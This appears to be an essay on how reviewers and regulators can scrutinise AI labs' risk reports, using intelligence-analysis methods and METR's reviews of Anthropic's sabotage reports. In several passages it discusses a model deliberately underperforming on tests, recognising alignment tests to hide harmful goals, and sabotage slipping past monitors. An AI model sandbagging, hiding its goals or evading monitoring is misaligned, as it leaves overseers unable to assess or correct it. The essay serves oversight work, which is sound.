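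Limits of this size are common in other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death to a member of the public from an industrial hazard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same annual figure as a goal for severe damage to a reactor's core. Aviation engineers use much lower limits and define their own terms. Under European certification guidance, a "remote" failure has a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. An aviation engineer and a former intelligence analyst could both approve the word "remote" in Lab L's report while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands.

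An alternative is to use bands that each cover a factor of ten:

| Band | Chance in the coming year | Matching ICD 203 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1 in 10 | Part of "very unlikely" and everything above it |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | "Almost no chance" and part of "very unlikely" |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | None |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |
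| 6 | Less than 1 in 100,000 | None |

The writers would also have to define the harm and the period. They might write, "We put the chance that M contributes to more than 50 deaths in the coming year in band 4." The board could then see that M exceeds its limit. With ordinary labels, readers may not know what they are comparing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk seem to have no strict definition.

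The usual objection is that such figures imply false precision. Nobody has observed thousands of models like M for a year and recorded how many caused a catastrophe. A lab would need about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe to show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 per trial (0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05), and no lab will ever have that record for its current model.

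A lab can instead break the risk into steps. It might estimate a 1 in 100 chance that M attempts serious sabotage, a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors miss it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the damage is catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. But if each estimate is three times too low, the true risk is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 370. The steps may also be related, since a model may attempt sabotage because it has found a gap in the monitoring.

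An experiment by Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gives the objection some support but mostly counts against it. They gave national security professionals scenarios with either numerical or verbal probabilities. Those who got numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what people who worry about false precision tend to predict. However, when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

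So the danger is greater for the people who write the numbers than for those who read them. Lab L should have its analysts estimate separately, then publish the range of their answers and how they reached them. A range that covers a factor of ten is hardly precise. If the analysts can't choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, they should admit it, so the board knows that nobody has shown that M meets its limit.

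In August, Anthropic wrote that it did not "have consensus on a specific likelihood" that automated research would lead to the worst outcomes it describes. This is a fair answer to a hard question, but it would have been more useful if the company had also given the range of its staff's estimates.

### Likelihood and confidence

Although people often use "confidence" as another word for probability, it can also mean how well founded a probability estimate is. Suppose one coin has been tossed 1,000 times and landed heads 500 times, and another coin is bent and has never been tossed. A sensible person might put the chance of heads at 50% for both, but the estimate for the tested coin is far better founded. If each coin then landed heads three times in a row, the estimate for the tested coin would barely move, while someone who started out thinking that every degree of bias was equally likely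 should raise the estimate for the bent coin to 80%.

ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can interpret the combination differently. Suppose Lab L writes, "We have high confidence that M is very unlikely to double the pace of research." One reader will think the lab has excellent evidence for a chance of 5–20%. Another will combine the two phrases and think the chance is close to zero. The lab can prevent this by using two sentences: "M is very unlikely (5–20%) to double the pace of research within six months. We have low confidence in this estimate, because the usage logs don't cover one team."

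However, the rule doesn't explain what "low confidence" means. A 2019 research note from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released with some redactions, criticizes the 2007 version of ICD 203 for never defining confidence levels. According to the note, agencies mostly agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but used different criteria for them. They all put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Most products seemed to default to "moderate".

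The separation rule came from complaints by senior customers. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts writing for the president's daily brief to put probability and confidence in separate statements, and ODNI extended the practice to all agencies in 2015. According to the note, the confusion continued. Under the 2015 text, confidence may depend on the logic, the quantity and quality of sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic, but analysts still have no definition of "high" or "low" confidence. The note lists four options: better guidance on the levels, a more rigorous version of them, a replacement, or no change.

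The paper also gives an example of a pair of statements that it considers nonsensical: that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, and that the analysts have low confidence in this. The criticism is reasonable, because weak evidence can't usually justify a probability of 95% or more for an unusual event. But it can be reasonable to give a rare event a very low probability with little evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a particular volcano can still say that it probably won't erupt tomorrow.

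The best option for AI developers is probably to replace the confidence label with an explanation. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) suggest that "confidence" mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree about the probability, and how far new information could change it. Lab L can report these separately. It could write that its analysts' estimates ranged from 4% to 30%, and that they would raise the central figure from 12% to about 35% if the tenth team turned out to use M heavily. A regulator could learn from this how fragile the forecast is and which data to request, but could learn neither from "moderate confidence".

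For rare catastrophes, low confidence should also change the likelihood itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about studies that found particle colliders safe. A safety argument may give a tiny probability, but the argument itself may be wrong. Suppose Lab L's analysis puts the risk from M at 1 in 10,000, and there is a 5% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

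0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysts made a mistake. A lab can't honestly claim a risk of 1 in 10,000 while admitting to doubts of this size about its own reasoning.

Anthropic seems to have followed similar logic in its August report, which raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web points out that Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and chose the higher one because of uncertainty. Both accounts can be true if the incidents made the company less sure of its arguments. It was sensible to raise the rating for that reason, but someone who sees only the new rating can't tell whether the company found a new danger or became less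 sure of an existing argument.

Anthropic's rating for automated research has a related problem, which is that doubts stated in the text may not have affected the rating. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company rated this risk "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. If every section gave likelihood and confidence on separate lines, readers could compare the two risks, and compare each with the previous report.

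### Two versions of one sentence

Redaction can change a probability without anyone writing something false. An example in Anthropic's August report became known because METR read the private version for its November review.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

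The number matters because of the doubling threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the company meets the threshold if it expects a doubling. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both a speed-up of 1.3 and one of 1.97. A reader who imagined 1.3 would have thought the threshold was far off, and might have been surprised in early November when, according to Cotra, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

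Anthropic's public sentence is defensible as a statement of its best guess, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company thought the true figure was probably lower. The company describes the threshold as a potential early warning, not evidence that the danger has arrived. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models the report covered was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When METR published its review alongside its acceleration study, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions in that study as commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity would be a weak reason for leaving the doubt out of the August sentence, because a competitor who has already been told that the speed-up is significant but below 2 gains little from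 learning that it might be slightly above.

The two versions imply very different probabilities. Suppose Anthropic's uncertainty about the speed-up followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. If the curve were centered on 1.97, the chance that the true speed-up was above 2 would be about 46%, a "roughly even chance" on the American scale. If it were centered on 1.85 instead, to reflect the company's belief that its estimate was probably too high, the chance would be about 31%, or "unlikely". Many readers of the flat public sentence would have assumed a chance of 5% or less.

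This suggests a check that a reviewer with access to both versions can make for every important judgment. ODNI asks that the message the customer receives be the one the analyst meant to send, and the reviewer can test that directly:

1. Ask the lab's analysts for a probability, such as the chance that the speed-up is 2 or more.
2. Show the public wording to ten people who have not seen the confidential report, and ask them the same question.
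3. If the typical answers differ by more than the analysts disagree among themselves, ask the lab to reword the public version.

Ten people are enough to reveal a gap as large as that between 5% and 31%, but not a subtle one. One added sentence can usually fix the problem. In this case it could have been, "Our central estimate is just below 2, and we think there is about a one in three chance that the true figure is higher." This discloses no test results or training methods. The reviewer should also check for errors in the opposite direction. If the public version had mentioned only that a doubling was plausible, and left out Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high, the speed-up would have looked larger than Anthropic thought it was.

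METR's own summary would not easily pass this test either, because it uses the word "plausible", which is missing from both official scales. One reader could take it to mean a 20% chance that the models had crossed the threshold, and another could take it to mean 60%. If METR's staff could not agree on a figure, they could have published the range of their estimates.

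## Testing the reasoning

Once a reviewer knows what "very unlikely" means and which records Lab L cites for that claim, they can ask whether the records justify it. Lab L could describe its benchmark, survey and usage logs accurately and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

Intelligence agencies test arguments with structured techniques, such as listing an argument's assumptions or comparing rival hypotheses. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as ways to deal with ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. Agencies adopted most of these techniques without testing whether they work, and later experiments on the best-known one have had discouraging results.

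### Reconstructing the argument

The argument in a risk assessment is often spread over many pages. The reviewer should first rewrite it as a short outline:

1. Write the main conclusion in one sentence, precisely enough that it could turn out false.
2. List the claims that support it, and the evidence for each.
3. Add the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims, including any the lab never stated.
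4. List other explanations for the same evidence.
5. List the signs that would change the judgment.

Lab L's outline might look like this:

| Part | Lab L's forecast |
|---|---|
| **Main conclusion** | There is a 5–20% chance that M will double the lab's rate of progress within six months |
| **Supporting claims** | M is only slightly better at research tasks than the previous model (benchmark). Staff do not expect a doubling (survey). Staff use M for a small part of their research (logs) |
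| **Assumptions** | The benchmark tasks resemble the lab's real work. Staff can judge how much M helps. The team missing from the logs is like the others. M and its tools will not improve much in six months |
| **Rival explanations** | M already helps a lot, but the lab tested it badly. M did badly on the tests deliberately |
| **Signs that would change the judgment** | The missing team uses M for most of its work. M's score rises sharply with better tools |

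The outline shows a weakness that is easy to miss in a long report. The benchmark and the logs cover only the present, so a forecast about the next six months depends on the survey. Someone who distrusts the survey has little reason to believe the forecast, unless the lab can defend its assumption that M won't improve much.

The reviewer should show the outline to the lab's writers before criticizing the report's reasoning. If they reply that the benchmark mattered most, and the outline doesn't show that, the report didn't make it clear. In October 2025, METR similarly found the relative importance of different evidence unclear in Anthropic's sabotage report. It advised Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed the conclusion had it come out differently.

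Lab L could publish nearly all of this outline. It contains no scores, survey answers or training methods, so a competitor would learn little from it. If an exact threshold is sensitive, the lab can give the figure to its regulator and describe it in words to the public. But an argument's structure can sometimes be sensitive too. If Lab L's case that nobody can steal M's weights depends on a single safeguard, a thief could learn from the published outline where to start.

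### Checking the assumptions

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold. They ask why they believe each assumption and when it would fail, and separate the well-supported assumptions from the doubtful ones. Then they work out whether and how the conclusion would change if each doubtful assumption were wrong.

Suppose programming takes up 40% of the work at Lab L, and M helps only with programming. Even if M made programming instant, the other 60% would remain, so the lab could work at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast. This calculation would support the forecast better than a survey of 20 people does.

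However, it depends on the assumption that M helps only with programming. If M sped up 70% of the work by a factor of 3.5, the pace would double:

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/3.5) = 2

The reviewer can now ask the lab how much of the work M could help with in six months' time. The calculation also assumes that researchers would keep doing the same mix of work. If writing code took almost no effort, they might run experiments they would never have attempted before.

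Outsiders can also find gaps by comparing a report's assumptions with those in the previous report. In its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusions would apply to other models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since a developer with weaker precautions might give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 omitted this condition. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) classed the omission as a significant issue, because the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker without the condition.

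### Comparing rival explanations

The analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is the best known structured technique. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to stop analysts from choosing a favorite explanation and collecting evidence for it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
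2. List the significant evidence for and against them.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well they fit.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Rank the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against them, with the least contradicted first.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few critical items.
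7. Report the conclusion, along with the alternatives.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

At Lab L, the table might begin like this:

| Evidence | M helps little | M helps a lot, but the lab tested it badly | M helps a lot, but did badly on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain on the benchmark | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Staff expect no doubling | Fits | Fits if the survey's wording influenced them | Poor fit, unless M also holds back in everyday work |
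| Nine teams use M little | Fits | Poor fit, unless the tenth team uses it heavily | Poor fit, unless M also holds back in everyday work |

The benchmark fits every column, so it can't show which explanation is right, however reassuring the score looks. The logs of the tenth team would be more useful. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that M helps little and a 20% chance that the lab tested it badly, setting deliberate failure aside. Suppose also that the tenth team would have an 80% chance of using M heavily if M helped a lot, but only a 10% chance if it helped little. Finding heavy use would then raise the 20% to

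(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

Finding light use would lower it to about 5%. A lab that leaves out these logs omits the evidence most likely to change the reader's mind.

ACH uses scores instead of probabilities like these. Analysts rate each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and one counts strongly against it, while its rival has no strong support and one item counts mildly against it. ACH ranks the rival first because its total is −1, compared with −2 for the other hypothesis. Heuer chose this rule because supporting evidence often fits several hypotheses. But the rule also discards informative evidence that fits one hypothesis much better than another.

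### What the experiments found

The most detailed test of ACH took place at a British intelligence organization. Researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to learn and use ACH, and 25 others to work however they liked. Both groups read about a captured man from an invented region with four tribes, and had to judge which tribe he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke. The right answer, calculated statistically, was a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe and lower chances for the others.

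Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that the analysts' four probabilities, which should have totaled 100%, added up to an average of 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. The probabilities were typically off by 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. The difference in error could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that ACH did harm, but it gives no sign that ACH helped.

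Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% reduced the error by 35%, and then averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Part of the gain from averaging was a mathematical effect that also appeared with random numbers. Still, Lab L could easily ask three people for separate estimates, check that each person's add up to 100%, and average them.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written work of the same 50 people, so it is not a second experiment. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose the right tribe, compared with eight of 24 in the control group. Only three ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the control group, probably because ACH has no step for such background rates. ACH did encourage some good habits. Fifteen users checked how far their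 conclusion depended on particular items of evidence, but only one person in the control group did.

Both papers acknowledge that real intelligence problems are messier than this puzzle, but argue that ACH should have been easier to apply to the puzzle. That argument is fair for weighing evidence but less convincing for thinking of explanations, because the puzzle supplied all four. Lab L's writers might never have considered that M did badly on purpose, and the experiment could not show whether using ACH would have led them to consider it.

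In a broader critique, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that structured techniques are used to reduce one bias without anyone measuring whether they create the opposite one. For example, training an analyst to be less overconfident may make them underconfident. Chang and colleagues also doubted that splitting a problem into dozens of small ratings makes judgments more reliable, since each rating is another chance to be inconsistent.

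Newer trials have mostly supported the critics. In one, 191 law students rated a criminal suspect's guilt, and those trained in ACH gave ratings similar to the others'. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table. Another trial gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same kind of information in different layouts. Most people who saw Heuer's layout or plain text relied only on supporting evidence, while most who saw the table turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, did not.

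The habit ACH is meant to correct, relying only on supporting evidence, may also be less common than Heuer feared. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed the evidence on both sides and only 19% relied solely on supporting evidence. A recent review of six experiments found that ACH as a whole had little or no benefit, though parts of it might help. In a web-based experiment, people using a more flexible technique reasoned better than those who followed a fixed sequence of steps or used no technique.

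### Reaching a judgment and showing it to others

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a technique helps its user reach a better judgment. Lab L's reviewer instead wants to see how the lab reached a forecast it has already made. A table of hypotheses might be a good way to show someone else what the writers considered, even if it is a poor way to think. Heuer recommended ACH partly because it leaves an audit trail.

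In the British experiment, Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 people who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. In the control group, all 16 people whose work could be checked reached conclusions consistent with it. So a neat table may not show how its writer decided, but a reviewer who has the table can at least see the mismatch and ask about it.

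RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* looked at a small sample of real intelligence publications. Those that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications, but in some, the key assumptions and the logic behind the technique were not transparent. The comparison was not an experiment, so analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many possible outcomes.

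None of these studies tested whether outsiders catch more mistakes when they can see an argument's structure. Somebody could test this cheaply by planting ten errors in an invented risk assessment, giving half the reviewers an outline of its argument as well, and counting the errors each group finds. Until then, the case for requiring an outline rests mainly on the common-sense point that a reviewer can't question an assumption nobody wrote down. Lab L's reviewer should ask for the table of rival explanations but ignore its total scores, and ask the writers for probabilities instead.

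AI may make the tables easier to produce. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now test many alternative hypotheses. That could help a reviewer with little time, but Lab L should not use M to look for weaknesses in the argument about M.

### Devil's advocates and rival teams

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they disagree with it. They write down the main judgment and its assumptions, choose the ones that look weakest, and search the evidence for gaps, errors and signs of deception. Then they present the best case for a different conclusion. At Lab L, the advocate might argue that M will double the pace because the tenth team already depends on it.

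After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 took US intelligence leaders by surprise, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal way to challenge analysts' conclusions. According to the CIA history *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the effort produced no decision. Israel's military intelligence, which had been even more surprised, did create a permanent unit to argue against its own assessments.

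Devil's advocacy has better experimental support than ACH, but people may discount an advocate who is only playing a part. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups thought more creatively when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed. Lab L should therefore look first for an employee who thinks the forecast is wrong. If three of the 20 people surveyed expected a doubling, one of them could write the opposing case.

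Another option is to give a rival team the same evidence and ask for its own assessment. The most famous example began in 1976, when critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let panels of outsiders examine the agency's secret evidence. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

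Team B raised some reasonable objections. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging" (assuming that an opponent thinks as you do) and with criticizing analysts for studying each Soviet weapons program in isolation. The CIA's own staff might never have questioned these habits.

But the outsiders on Team B had strong views of their own. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes them as hardline, and their errors tended to exaggerate the Soviet threat. They suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was about 235. They also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, and took this as a reason to suspect that the Soviets might have secretly deployed a system that could. US analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

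The exercise was also rushed. Team B wrote in its report that its members had twelve weeks or less, that this "clearly was insufficient", and that the result had flaws, but it remained confident in its criticisms. The episode was still controversial in February 1978, when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* with senators' separate views attached.

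A rival team can check the report's authors for bias, but it also brings its own. If Lab L's executives chose the team, they might pick people who are even less worried about M than the authors are. If the lab's fiercest critics chose it, the team might treat every low score as proof that M was hiding something. The simplest remedy is to let each side nominate half the members. The team should also have to list its assumptions and say what evidence would change its mind, as the authors did.

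### How METR reviewed two sabotage reports

Anthropic already has something like an internal rival team, called Alignment Stress-Testing. In two sabotage reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The team reviewed both reports, and Anthropic showed METR drafts of those reviews. METR then wrote its own reviews, which are among the best public examples of how to critique a confidential argument.

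| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| **Anthropic's argument** | Three general claims and nine ways that sabotage could happen | Four general claims and eight ways |
| **What METR received** | The unredacted report, the draft internal review, sample test data, earlier internal evidence, written answers and interviews | The unredacted report, the draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
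| **Objections left after revision** | Three significant, nine minor | Six significant, nine minor |
| **METR's view of the main conclusion** | Agreed | Agreed |

For each claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed with the claim, given everything it knew. METR could use evidence from outside the report to answer the last question. In March, as in its May review, it relied partly on the public's use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident.

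METR's main objection in October was to a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its tests would have revealed bad intentions, relying on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognizing a test, or holding a bad goal, might not be a complex task, so the claim could be true and still not support the conclusion. METR thought this made some of Anthropic's statements overconfident, but it still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

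METR's two main objections in March were that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for harmful goals, and that the survey of 16 staff was weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the tests. Three of Anthropic's eight arguments about particular kinds of sabotage also relied on the tests, so METR lowered its rating of all three. An outline lets a reader see everything that depends on a doubtful claim.

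METR sorted its objections by severity. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, while significant issues created real uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the main conclusion. Critical issues would probably affect it, and METR found none. The scale is sensible, but it rates each objection separately. If each of the six significant issues in March had an independent 4% chance of overturning the conclusion, the chance that at least one did would be about 22% (1 − 0.96^6). Reviewers should therefore also rate the objections' combined effect.

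Anthropic changed both reports in response. An earlier version of the October review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, about twice as many as the final version. In 2026, METR sent Anthropic its first review on February 25 and received a revised report six days later. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions. One significant issue was that Anthropic's central argument considered mainly one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals, when other stages might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not stated in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

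These numbers suggest that the reviews improved the reports, but they don't show how. METR objected to two sentences because Anthropic did not explain the reasoning behind them. Anthropic could have satisfied METR by adding the reasoning or deleting the sentences, but only adding the reasoning would have strengthened the argument. Lab L's reviewer should publish each objection with the old and new wording wherever secrecy allows.

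Outsiders have a harder time following answers that a company gives a reviewer privately. METR labeled the objections that it dropped or softened because of private correspondence, so that readers would know the answers were not in the published report. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the company's other experiments.

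METR recommends that readers use its review of the February 11 version, the report as METR first received it. This is good advice for anyone judging the company as well as the document. The revised text reflects METR's help, so the original is better evidence of how well Anthropic argues on its own, as it will have to when nobody outside is checking.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out such an argument more formally, in a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The writers divide a main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They often draw the result as a diagram, so that a reader can trace which claims depend on any given test result.

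Lab L's main claim might be that its researchers can safely use M for the next six months. It could support this by arguing that M is very unlikely to double the pace of research in that time, and that the lab's safeguards could cope if it did. Setting out the claims this way shows how important the forecast is, because an error in it would matter much less if the safeguards could cope with a doubling.

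Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed four kinds of argument that a safety case for advanced AI could use: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Like safety cases, Anthropic's sabotage reports divide a conclusion about risk into numbered claims, although METR still had to ask which evidence mattered most.

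A risk assessment can conclude that a danger is high, but a safety case is meant to show that the danger is acceptable. Having a fixed conclusion makes the argument easier to follow, but it also gives the writers a stronger reason to look only for support. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) avoids that problem, at least in principle, because it starts with several explanations. A reviewer who receives a safety case should therefore also ask for the strongest case against it.

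The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft illustrates this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, led the work on it. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and should have identified the fire risk. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

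An independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, was supposed to catch such failures, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the work without properly reading the reports. If Lab L sends its regulator a safety case with a reviewer's approval, the regulator should ask which evidence the reviewer opened.

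## Scoring the report against a checklist

By this stage the reviewer has pages of notes on Lab L's missing records, vague wording and unstated assumptions. A regulator that receives reports from six labs may want something shorter, such as a grade it can compare across labs and quarters. US intelligence agencies have graded their own analysis for years, and researchers have tested how well the agencies' grading scale works.

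### How US agencies grade analysis

ODNI reviews analysis from all the agencies and reports to Congress. Each agency must also evaluate its own products and report to ODNI every year. ODNI chooses regions or subjects for each of its reviews, supplies the rating criteria, and picks good examples for training.

The criteria fill a 26-page document that ODNI has apparently never published. Tim van Gelder, whose research group in Melbourne has studied it, describes it in a blog post. Each of the nine standards comes with about a page of guidance. On eight of them, raters choose between poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). The other, on accurate judgments, has the unnumbered levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These seem to describe how analysts stated a judgment, since raters often can't know yet whether it was right.

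Two raters assess each product and agree on the grades, then a third checks their work. They explain each grade in writing and enter the results in a database. They should allow for a product's length, purpose and deadline. Lab L could fairly ask for the same allowance for a two-page warning it wrote overnight, but not for a report that took three months.

### How far raters agree

Van Gelder first asks about inter-rater reliability, meaning whether two teams of raters would give the same report the same grades. Statisticians often express this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means that all raters give a report the same score, and 0 means that the scores contain no information about which reports are better.

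*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes what seems to be the first published test of the official scale. The 15 hired raters had, or were studying for, higher degrees in the humanities and had experience marking essays. After two hours of training, they spent four days independently grading 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. They used all the official criteria except the one on changes from earlier analysis, because there was no earlier analysis.

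| Number of raters averaged | Reliability | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because a report's real quality affects every rater's score, while the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the size of the gain. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

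kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of four raters has a reliability of (4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or about 0.73. For the Melbourne raters, the same formula predicts a reliability of 0.63 with three raters and 0.90 with fifteen, close to the observed values.

The difference matters when a regulator compares labs. Suppose one rater's scores for different reports have a standard deviation of five points on a 24-point scale, and a reliability of 0.4. Then 60% of the variance is noise, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 points (the square root of 0.6 × 25). If this rater gives Lab L 14 points and a competitor 19, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so the two reports could easily be equally good. Averaging the scores of four such raters would reduce this to about 2.7 points, and a five-point gap would then be fairly good evidence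 of a real difference.

A shorter checklist can also be more reliable. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the criterion on charts and other visual material, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Adding three more raters instead would have raised it only slightly more.

These figures may not apply to ODNI's own staff, who have more practice with the standards but also grade harder material. ODNI's raters also discuss their grades, whereas the study averaged independent scores. Discussion can reveal a fault that one rater missed, but it can also let the most persuasive rater decide the grade. A regulator could get most of the benefit of both methods by having raters record their scores before discussing them.

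### Language models as extra raters

Language models could supply as many extra raters as a regulator wanted, at little cost. But averaging scores cancels out only mistakes that raters make independently. Ten runs of one model might agree almost perfectly because they all miss the same fault, and that agreement would still raise the reliability calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

There is little direct evidence on how well models would do this job. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises the question of how to verify that model-written summaries meet the standards, but it gives no results and concerns models as writers, not graders. On a much easier task, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.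 They also found that models used as judges tended to favor longer answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a regulator should check whether they still have this bias, because a lab can easily make a report longer.

A regulator could test a model on reports that contain planted errors and that human experts have already graded. Until somebody does this, it is safer to have a model list possible faults for a person to confirm. Lab L should not supply the model.

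### Whether a high grade means a good forecast

Raters can agree and still misjudge a report's quality. In Melbourne, one rater complained that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a report could get "fair" for stating a probability without explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. A lab that learned to write for such a scale would explain less to avoid losing marks.

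Van Gelder thinks tired or bored raters are especially likely to reward form over substance, because grading properly is hard work. To judge whether Lab L considered the right alternatives, for example, a rater has to think of the alternatives first. Van Gelder reports that in another study by the same group, grades on the official scale broadly matched experts' assessments. This is mildly reassuring, but the experts belonged to the research team, and they judged the quality of the reports rather than whether the conclusions came true.

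Nobody appears to have published a test of whether highly graded intelligence reports make more accurate forecasts. Marcoci and colleagues leave the question to future research. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) suggest that some of the profession's current practices may make analysis worse.

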